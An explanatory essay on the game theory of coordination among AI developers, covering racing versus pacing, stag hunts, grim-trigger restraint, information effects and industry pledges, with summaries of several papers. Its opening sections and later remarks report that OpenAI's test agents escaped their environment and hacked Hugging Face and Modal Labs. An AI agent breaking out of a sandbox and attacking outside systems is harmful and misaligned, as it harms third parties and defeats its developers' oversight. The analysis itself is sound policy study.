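# Can AI developers coordinate without enforcement? Pledges, markets, governments and treaties compared

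## The coordination problem in AI development

The coordination problem in artificial intelligence (AI) development is that each company or state building advanced AI gains by moving faster, or more carelessly, than all of them together would choose. It is a collective action problem, like overfishing and climate change. In July 2026 the news site Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, described the leading American laboratories as facing a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a laboratory or country that slows down alone risks defeat. By then more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development.

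Companies and states would both have to coordinate. Companies compete for customers, investment and staff, and a national government can in principle bind all those that operate on its territory. States compete for economic and military advantage, and no higher authority can bind them. According to Axios, American laboratories and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone, so an agreement among one country's companies can fail because of what companies in another country are doing.

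The parties could coordinate on the pace of development, spending for safety, or the release of finished systems. According to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, responsible development requires a company to test during development, research social effects, and be willing to delay a release or abandon a project. All of this takes money and time, and delays hurt a company most when being first is very valuable. Below, "racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means developing no faster than safety measures can keep up.

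### Five developers

Racing is a problem because of its externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Those companies bore a cost of OpenAI's testing. Askell and colleagues argue that a company will tend to spend too little on preventing such harm because it does not bear the full loss to society.

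In a simple numerical example of these incentives, five developers each choose once, at the same time, between racing and pacing. Racing brings a developer a gain of 10, in any unit of value, and causes an expected harm of 40. (Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so 40 could stand for a 1% chance of losing 4,000.) Of that harm, 4 falls on each of the five developers, including the racer, and 20 falls on the public. Pacing brings no gain and causes no harm.

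A developer that races keeps the whole gain of 10 and bears only 4 of the harm it causes, so racing leaves it 6 better off than pacing, whatever the others do. If *k* of the others race, it gets −4*k* by pacing and 10 − 4(*k* + 1) = 6 − 4*k* by racing.

| Other developers racing | Payoff from pacing | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −8 | −2 |
| 3 | −12 | −6 |
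| 4 | −16 | −10 |

All five developers therefore race, and each ends at −10. If all five had paced, each would have ended at 0. The public loses 100 if all five race and nothing if all five pace. This is a five-player prisoner's dilemma, and the developers have reason to regret the result even if they care nothing for the public, because each decision to race gives one developer 10 and causes the five a combined loss of 20.

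In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium here is for all five developers to race. All five pacing is not an equilibrium, because any one developer could switch to racing and collect 6 while the other four each lose 4. That developer would be free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself.

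If the five promise one another to pace, the promise alone changes no number in the table. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, a study of a similar game between countries, uses the standard term "cheap talk" for promises that the parties are free to break. A commitment, by contrast, is a promise that the promiser cannot later gain by breaking. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party keeps it out of self-interest, with no outside body to compel it. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* gives the corresponding test for a group of countries, which is whether any member would gain by leaving. The promise in the example fails this test because all five would gain by leaving.

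A developer can undo the agreement by refusing to join (a failure of participation) or by joining and then racing in secret (a failure of compliance). Both have a payoff of 6, but they call for different remedies. Verification, which lets others check that a limit is being kept, exposes secret racing but doesn't address open refusal. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* adopts a finer division from earlier work on climate agreements, in which countries need incentives to ratify a treaty with deep commitments, to stay in it, and to comply with it. Depth matters because a treaty that requires almost nothing can have full participation and perfect compliance.

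### When trust is enough

In a variant of this example, a developer still gains 10 by racing, but a single racer causes all the harm that five caused before (20 to each developer and 100 to the public), and further racers add none. A developer that races now gets 10 − 20 = −10 whatever the others do. A developer that paces gets 0 if all the others pace, and −20 if any of them races.

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where all developers pace and get 0 and one where all race and get −10, the same payoffs as before. But a developer that expects the others to pace now wants to pace too, because racing alone would lower its payoff by 10. It needs no threat or payment, only enough confidence that the others will pace.

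Trust is enough for coordination in a stag hunt, but five developers need much more of it than two. With five, a developer does better by pacing than by racing when the chance that all four others pace is above one half. If the four decide independently, the developer must be about 84% sure of each of them, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. With a single rival, 50% would be enough.

Moving in turn can help developers coordinate. Varian's economic analysis of computer security, *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that in a closely related game, only the best equilibrium survives when the parties move in turn and each can observe the move before. The five-developer stag hunt works the same way. The last developer will pace if it sees the other four pace. The fourth can foresee this and paces as well, and so on back to the first. This requires that rivals can observe pacing and that no developer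 can quietly resume racing afterwards, which are hard conditions for software companies to meet.

A stag hunt is a coordination game, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes agreements in such games as "generally self-enforcing". They need no monitoring once reached, but the parties may disagree about which agreement to make. For example, a freeze at present levels of capability suits the leading developer, but a freeze that lets the others catch up first does not. If the parties deal with each other repeatedly, one may even accept a failed round or two in the hope of better terms.

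What will work depends on which game the developers are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer is 6 better off racing even if it is certain that the others will pace, so somebody must change the payoffs or remove the choice. In the stag hunt, heavy enforcement may be unnecessary, and the danger is careless talk about what rivals will do. A developer that hears every day that its rivals will never slow down may race for that reason alone, even though all five would have preferred to pace.

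### Which game is it?

The answer depends first on how much of the harm a developer expects to bear itself. In the original example, that share is 4 per racer. Below 2, the five developers are better off if they all race than if they all pace, so they face no dilemma, even if the public still suffers. Between 2 and 10, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10, each developer is better off pacing and does so without any agreement.

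*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates how counting the harm from unsafe development can change what kind of game an AI race is. In each round of its game, two players get 2 each if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. Game theorists call this kind of game, in which the tempting choice is also better for the pair, "Deadlock". The dilemma appears only over the whole race, where unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss, so they do worse than the safe pair once the risk passes about 13%.

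Similar dividing lines appear in models of states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost all economically relevant work) and pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varies the harm from losing control relative to the prize for winning. When the states consider that harm small, and especially when they are nearly level, racing is the only equilibrium. This region includes the prisoner's dilemma. When they consider the harm large enough, both pause out of self-interest. There are two regions between these extremes. In one, a stag hunt, each state prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do the same. In the other, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The five-developer example omits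 this last case because it treats all developers as equals.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. However, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar general pattern in a different model, which follows two firms over time. Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium at low danger, both are at intermediate danger, and only pacing is at high danger.

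Other writers disagree about whether racing is always advantageous. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, argues that AI development meets five conditions for a coordination failure that resists the usual solutions, including that racing is advantageous whatever others do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this for states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that the risks of racing are larger and the prize smaller than advocates of racing suppose, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The incentives may also depend on what the parties are trying to agree on. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. On that view, an agreement on testing standards could hold without enforcement, but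 an agreement on the speed of development could not.

These models show what follows if the harm is a certain size, but none of them measures it. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how large the harm is.

### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

Safety from a common disaster is a public good. By the usual definition, one person's use of a public good does not make it unavailable to others, and typically nobody can keep others from enjoying it (Whiteside 2009, *Why Cooperate?*, a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book of the same name). A lighthouse is the textbook example. People undersupply such goods because each can enjoy what the others provide.

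The size of the shortfall depends on how individual efforts combine. Varian illustrates this with the defence of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work put into it, the city's safety depends on the sum of efforts. If the enemy will come over the wall at its lowest point, safety depends on the weakest effort. If there are several walls, one behind another, safety depends on the best effort, because only the highest wall matters.

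AI safety contains goods of each type. Once a method for making models safer is published, every developer can use it, and the best method makes the others redundant. Reports of accidents and near misses are closer to a sum, because each adds to what everyone knows. Restraint can depend on the weakest effort. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gotten ahead of safety measures, so a pause by the firm behind does not reduce it. If four developers pace themselves and the fifth races, the world's most capable system soon advances at the fifth developer's speed.

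Hirshleifer (1983), who introduced this classification in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, found that undersupply is milder for weakest-link goods, and worse for best-shot goods, than for goods that depend on the sum of efforts. When the weakest effort decides, a party that slackens loses the good too and cannot rely on the efforts of others. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play such games in turn and found the predicted pattern, with the least free riding in the weakest-link game and the most in the best-shot game.

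The stag hunt above is a weakest-link game, which is why pacing can be an equilibrium. But in Varian's analysis, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of safety for everyone, so four cautious developers cannot make up for a fifth that doubts the danger or is close to bankruptcy. If the parties are drawn at random, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one with a very low ratio.

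### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead with a dangerous project, even if none of them is selfish. Suppose each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of going ahead. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10%, this is 41% for five developers, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty.

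Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply this formula to people who all want the common good but disagree about what it requires. Each person estimates a project's value with some random error. When the project is harmful, the person who overestimates its value most will start it. In one of their cases, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile, and with four people the chance that somebody starts it is about 50%. Their historical example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released some two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but his release alone was enough, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

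Better incentives would not solve this problem, since nobody in the model is acting for private gain. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the parties pool their evidence or, if they cannot, that each require stronger evidence before acting alone. A cautious person would estimate the project's value assuming that everyone else has considered it and declined. In a version of the model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, a person deciding alone could act on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on one above 1.

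The formula assumes that developers decide independently, but AI developers read the same research and watch one another closely. Shared judgement lowers the danger, because if all five reach the same verdict from the same evidence, the chance of a mistake falls from 41% back to 10%. Rivalry raises it, since the first developer to go ahead gives the rest a reason to follow.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, rejects Bostrom and colleagues' case for conformity, noting that they concede history does not bear it out. Many good things began with somebody who ignored the majority. The objection is strongest for projects that people can stop or reverse. It is weaker for the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), because a developer cannot take them back once others have copied them.

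The reverse of the curse can affect agreements. When a project needs everyone's consent, any one party can block it, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of refusing to sign, an agreement that needs all five signatures fails 41% of the time. Weakest-link restraint may need every developer's consent, which would make it hard to achieve.

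### Doubts about the harmful race

Some people doubt that competition in AI is harmful in the first place, and their arguments amount to different numbers in the example.

The example's gain of 10 from racing may be too high. Askell and colleagues, who worry about underinvestment in safety, acknowledge that the advantage of being first may be weak or absent. A company that comes second can build on the leader's research and knows more about the market and the regulations it will face, and some studies of other industries find that late entrants often do better. If the gain from racing were less than 4, no developer in the example would race. The employees who signed the 2026 petition seem to think the gain is larger, since they cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory can slow down alone. They work inside the companies, but they could still be wrong about the market.

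A second argument is that competition promotes safety. Customers avoid products that hurt them, and a company that sells such products loses its reputation and invites lawsuits and regulation. If everyone had perfect information, companies in a well-functioning market would invest the right amount in safety. This argument is reasonable for faults that customers can notice. It is weaker when customers cannot judge the product, which Askell and colleagues expect to be mostly the case for complex AI models. It is weakest when the victims are not customers, as was the case for Hugging Face and Modal Labs in the July incident.

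Others point out that the example omits the public benefits of faster development, such as earlier medical advances or higher productivity, which would be worth a great deal. Each decision to race leaves society worse off by 30 (a harm of 40 less the developer's gain of 10), so a public benefit above 30 would make racing the right choice for society as a whole.

Another argument is that a rival's victory would be worse than the race. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as quoted by Roussel and colleagues. This is a reason not to pause alone, which is already the losing choice in the example, but it has little force against pausing together. According to Fudenberg and Koh, critics including Doctorow and Horowitz also object that government intervention could mainly protect the profits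 of established firms. That objection concerns the effects of a remedy, so one can accept it and still think the race harmful.

### Three families of remedy

The proposed remedies differ in how they affect the 6 that a developer gains by racing. *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) sorts solutions into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned. A similar division into enforced, incentive-based and decentralised remedies fits the example more closely.

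In enforced coordination, a body with the power to punish makes a rule binding even on those who did not agree to it. A national government can do this with its own companies, and a single authority could do it if it controlled all advanced development.

Incentive-based remedies leave developers free to race or pace but change the payoffs. They include taxes, tradable permits, liability for damage, insurance premiums, customer preferences and private auditors whose approval a company needs in order to sell. Any measure that lowers the payoff from racing by more than 6 makes pacing the better choice. Most of these remedies still need a state to collect taxes or enforce court judgments.

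Changing the payoffs can also turn one game into another. *Earth stewardship*, drawing on Barrett's work, describes how a prisoner's dilemma among countries becomes a coordination problem once each prefers to do its part provided that most others do. Its example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, where the threat of trade restrictions against non-members helped bring countries in. Suppose, in the five-developer example, that every developer that paces refuses business worth 2 to any developer that races. A lone racer loses 8 in trade and ends up 2 worse off than if it had paced. If all five race, nobody refuses any business and each still does better by racing, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

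Decentralised remedies, such as public pledges, bargains with side payments, and threats to resume racing if a rival does, rely on the parties alone. Agreements between states are also decentralised among the states themselves, although a state that joins can use its own law to bind domestic companies. Barrett (1999) concludes that in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good". AI developers, however, choose again with every new model and can see some of what the others did last time.

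## Restraint kept up by the threat of renewed racing

Rivals that meet repeatedly can restrain one another without an outside authority, because a developer that races now gives the others a reason to race later. Suppose the five developers choose between racing and pacing once per period, for example with each new generation of models. Each follows what game theorists call a grim trigger, pacing until another developer breaks the agreement and then racing for good.

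A developer that secretly races gets 6 per period until the others notice. From then on all five race, and it gets −10 per period. Let *d* be the weight a developer puts on the next period relative to the present one, so that a payoff *n* periods away counts for *d*ⁿ times its face value. If the others notice after *k* periods, the developer gains 6(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*) before they notice and loses 10*d*ᵏ/(1 − *d*) afterwards. Pacing throughout would have brought it 0. Racing secretly is no better than pacing if 6(1 − *d*ᵏ) is no more than 10*d*ᵏ, which means *d*ᵏ is at least 6/16, or 0.375.

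At *d* = 0.9, the threat works if the others notice within nine periods, since 0.9⁹ (about 0.39) is above the threshold of 0.375 and 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.35) is below it. Impatient developers are harder to deter. At *d* = 0.5, the others must notice within one period, and if *d* is below 0.375, even one period is too long. A developer close to bankruptcy has a low *d* because it may not survive to face the consequences.

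The threat is credible because once the others race, each developer's payoff is 6 higher if it races than if it paces, so no developer has to hurt itself to punish another. For the same reason, all five racing from the start is still an equilibrium, so the threat makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

### When the threat fails

The threat works only if more than one rival would carry it out. If only one of the other four raced in response, the developer that broke the agreement would still get 2 per period and would not be deterred. If two responded, it would get −2, and at *d* = 0.9 they would have to notice the breach within two periods, instead of nine, to deter it. A rival may fail to respond because it lacks the money or the computing power to race.

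A grim trigger also hurts every developer when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each period that a false report of cheating sets off the race. At *d* = 0.9, the agreement is then worth about −31 to each developer, compared with 0 without false reports and −100 if all five raced from the start. If everyone instead races for only one period after a report and then returns to pacing, the loss from false reports falls to about 4. This milder rule still deters a breach that the others notice after one period, because a loss of 10 in the next period, weighted at 0.9, outweighs the gain of 6.

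No threat of renewed racing can deter a breach that wins the race outright, because the developer that broke the agreement never reaches the periods in which it would get −10, however patient it is. Even a chance of winning outright weakens the threat. Suppose the secret lead has an even chance of being decisive by the time the others notice, and the winner then gets 0 per period, with no further prize. *d*ᵏ must now be at least 6/11, so at *d* = 0.9 the limit on *k* falls from nine periods to five. The others have to discover the breach within the response window, the time a party has to react to a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive.

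A known end to the race has a similar effect. In the last period, no developer has to fear later racing, so all five race. Since they will race then anyway, they have nothing to lose by racing in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Developers can therefore undermine an agreement by coming to believe that the next generation of models will settle the contest.

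### A race between two firms

In the example, each period is a fresh start, but a real developer keeps the capability it gains while racing. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A firm that develops at speed *g* is pacing.

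The firms face no danger while both stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both face a risk of disaster per unit of time, which may grow as that firm moves further beyond the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each unit of capability a firm adds raises its profits by *a*, and each unit its rival adds lowers them by *b*, where *a* is larger than *b*.

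Profits grow at rate *a* − *b* if both firms race and at *g*(*a* − *b*) if both pace. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) to growth, and the firms prefer it to pacing together as long as the risk is below that cutoff. If the risk varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant risk at which racing would be worth the same.

The higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*a*, applies to a firm leading a rival that never slows down. Since only the leader's capability creates danger, it can remove that danger for a while by slowing to speed *g*. It gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*a* and gets no relief from competition in return. If the risk is above this cutoff, a short slowdown is still worthwhile for the leader.

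In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. They discount future profits at a rate of 3. The table applies these numbers to three levels of constant risk. Each entry is the present value of all a firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current rate of profit, when both firms start at the safety threshold.

| Risk per unit of time | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which is an equilibrium |
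|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

At a risk of 0.25, no threat can sustain pacing, because both firms prefer to race. Either can secure at least 0.444 by racing, whatever its rival does, so neither will settle for 0.400 from pacing. Only a large risk would change this. If racing made every company's profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than pacing would, profit-maximising firms would prefer to race together until the risk of disaster reached about 20% a year.

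At 0.9, both firms would rather pace together, but either racing or pacing can persist. Racing persists because a firm that slows down alone is worse off. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the payoffs for a leader at the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.345 by racing at once and 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. Pacing persists if each firm threatens to race permanently once either stops pacing. Because each firm sees the other's speed immediately, neither can gain a head start by racing first, so the threat works whenever pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together.

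*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes two chief executives whose stated preferences fit this middle case. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". However, a company that expected never to face the choice could make the same statements.

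When the risk is above 1.0, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. At a risk of 1.5, for example, the leader gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival keeps racing.

Restraint is harder to sustain when one firm is ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races while the leader waits for it, which means the leader gives up its advantage. The leader will do this only if capability is not too far beyond the threshold. If safety is far behind, waiting means a long period of lost growth under continuing danger, so the leader keeps racing. Two level firms will also race if they start far enough beyond the threshold, so an agreement that would have held early in a race may fail later.

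Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to a faster threshold gives up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Firms that face a risk of 0.25 can then sustain pacing, which they could not before. But when the risk rises in proportion to distance, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

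### Hidden models and distrust

AI companies usually have more capable models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag before a model becomes visible to the rival and begins to earn money and create danger. A firm can then race in secret during the lag and keep the resulting lead when its rival responds.

The lag in detecting secret racing matters most at intermediate risk, where the threat of renewed racing sustains the agreement. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, the formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.61 units of time. By then, a secret racer has a lead that will raise its profits about 84% above what it would have earned by pacing. At a risk of 0.6, the tolerable lag is only about 0.09, enough for a gain of 9%, and at the lower cutoff it is zero. Pacing fails at any lag below that cutoff, but it can survive any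 lag above the higher cutoff because a firm there gains nothing from secret racing.

Companies could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators embedded in the company. This would not ensure pacing, because in this version of the model both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every level of risk. The assumption that an AI system creates no danger while it remains internal is also doubtful, since the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident did their damage during testing.

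*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, and that danger comes from developing a model rather than having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite level of capability, provided the risk eventually outweighs the gain from going further. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. Stopping first is then not worthwhile, because each firm expects its rival to keep advancing for too long before noticing.

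Firms may also doubt that their rivals respond to incentives. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting each firm suspect, to varying degrees, that the other will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Better monitoring can then make things worse, because each firm would like to stop second. A firm that would quickly learn that its rival had stopped loses little by waiting for proof, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

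### Harm to the public and disagreement about risk

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* count a disaster only as the end of their own profits, so at a risk of 0.25 they race no matter how many other people it would hurt. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of the wider harm into account. But when profits from development are high enough relative to the discount rate and the risk, the two firms can earn more by cooperating to take long turns at dangerous development than by pacing, so an agreement that makes both richer could leave the public worse off.

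The model also makes the strong assumption that both firms know the risk and agree about it, though developers have argued for years over how dangerous advanced AI is. Suppose one firm believes the risk is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.25. The second firm expects a payoff of 0.444 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so its rival's threat to race does not deter it. The outcome depends on the less worried firm, and evidence that raises its estimate of the risk may do more for restraint than a stronger threat.

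The model in *Racing to Ruin* has only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh say that the argument for stopping extends to any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops. The first firm to stop knows that the others will see it, as does each firm that stops after it, until only one firm remains and it prefers to stop too. They don't extend the argument to cases with delays or distrust.

### More rivals and more information

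*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines the effect of the number of rivals in a race that happens only once, so nobody can threaten to respond later. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

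A team that cuts safety bears the extra risk only if it wins. With *n* evenly matched teams, its chance of winning is 1/*n*, so each cut adds less to the team's expected risk as the number of rivals grows. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the benefit of a cut does not shrink in the same way as rivals are added, and they take more risk. The table gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

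| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Lowering enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67% to 45% when there are five teams that know everyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also find that adding rivals, which usually raises the risk, can lower it when teams know only their own capability. In that case, weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a larger group is less likely to have a weak winner. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

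Repeated play changes how the number of developers affects restraint. In the five-developer example, retaliation by four rivals hurts more than retaliation by one, which strengthens the threat. But each developer also has more competitors to watch and is more likely to face one that does not care about retaliation. A merger would reduce the number of teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, though it could also remove a rival whose threat of retaliation restrained the others.

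Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger is compatible with the case for openness about internal models, because the two results concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how able their rivals are before making a single choice, and a leader that discovers a close competitor cuts safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond to it. An inspector who confirmed that a company was keeping to an agreed limit, without disclosing how good its researchers or methods were, would let rivals respond to its conduct while revealing less about its ability.

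*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that even knowledge of capabilities can reduce danger. Its model has two states facing a choice like the one the teams face in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the better performer does not always win. The better performer's chance of winning depends on "decisiveness", a measure of how reliably a lead produces victory. At a decisiveness of 6, for instance, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case, in which any lead guarantees victory.

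With public knowledge in this model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. High decisiveness itself usually makes a race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to change the winner. The danger also grows when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, since each state can then rely partly on the other's precautions.

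Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with past arms races. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and American planners, who could not check, believed they were behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, revealed a close rival and started a race in space. The paper gives one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, so these cases make the model plausible but don't test it.

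We don't yet know how decisive a lead in AI would be. If companies could soon copy any advance, a lead would not be very decisive, and openness about capabilities would probably be safe. But a developer would see the race as highly decisive if it expected its next model to speed up its own research so much that no rival could catch up. That belief would also weaken the threat of later retaliation.

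### When nature does the punishing

Rivals may not need to threaten one another if crossing a line would bring disaster on all of them. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that fear of the disaster is then enough to make them keep an agreement to stay on the safe side. This fear turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, provided everyone knows where the line is.

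In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with 500 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to 10 more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every member lost €15. Students first announced non-binding pledges, then chose in a single round how many chips to buy.

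The threshold was 150 chips for some groups. For others, a computer drew it from a range centred on 150 after the students had chosen, with every value equally likely. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, more than the chip costs. If the range is 20 chips wide, the extra chip is worth only €0.75. In theory, cooperation can therefore hold up to a range of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips, and fails beyond it.

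| Threshold | Groups, out of ten, that were sure to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the three conditions with more uncertainty, only one of the thirty groups had any chance, which was 7%. Yet even in the widest range, cooperation would have left the students better off. If all ten had bought all their chips, each would have ended €1 down, compared with €15 if nobody had bought any.

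Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. Groups in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), still cooperated when they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later experimental paper, cites evidence that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold.

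These experiments bear directly on Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which both firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies. AI developers do not know this or even share an agreed range of possibilities, as the students did, and each can choose to believe that the threshold is still far away. Cooperation was also easier in the experiment because generous students could make up for a selfish one by buying more of the group's chips. Cautious developers may be unable to make up for a less cautious one, because restraint can depend on whichever developer makes the least effort.

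In other respects the students had a harder task than developers would. They chose only once, so they could not respond to one another's purchases, and they had little to lose. In Barrett and Dannenberg's theory, the dividing line rises in proportion to the loss. If missing the threshold had cost €100 instead of €15, the line would have been at about 105 chips, and cooperation could have been an equilibrium in all five conditions. Developers who believed they would lose everything in a disaster might therefore hold back without knowing where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg never varied the €15 loss, so their results do not show whether people would behave that way.

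## Public pledges and industry accords

An AI company can also announce publicly that it will hold back, whether or not a rival has threatened it. In the five-developer example, a developer would still gain 6 by racing after such an announcement. But the company may influence rivals by setting an example they find profitable to copy, or by promising to slow down if they do too.

### The race to the top

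Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the first method the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that other companies can adopt the safety methods a careful company publishes, that its good practices attract talented people, and that its published risk analyses help society oversee the industry. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media.

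Suppose that in the five-developer example, a good safety record raises a developer's payoff by 2 by attracting recruits and customers. The developer will adopt any practice that lowers its payoff by less than 2, such as publishing test results, and its rivals have the same reason to do so. It will not pace, because pacing lowers its payoff by 6. A race to the top can therefore spread precautions that lower payoffs only slightly through an industry without slowing development.

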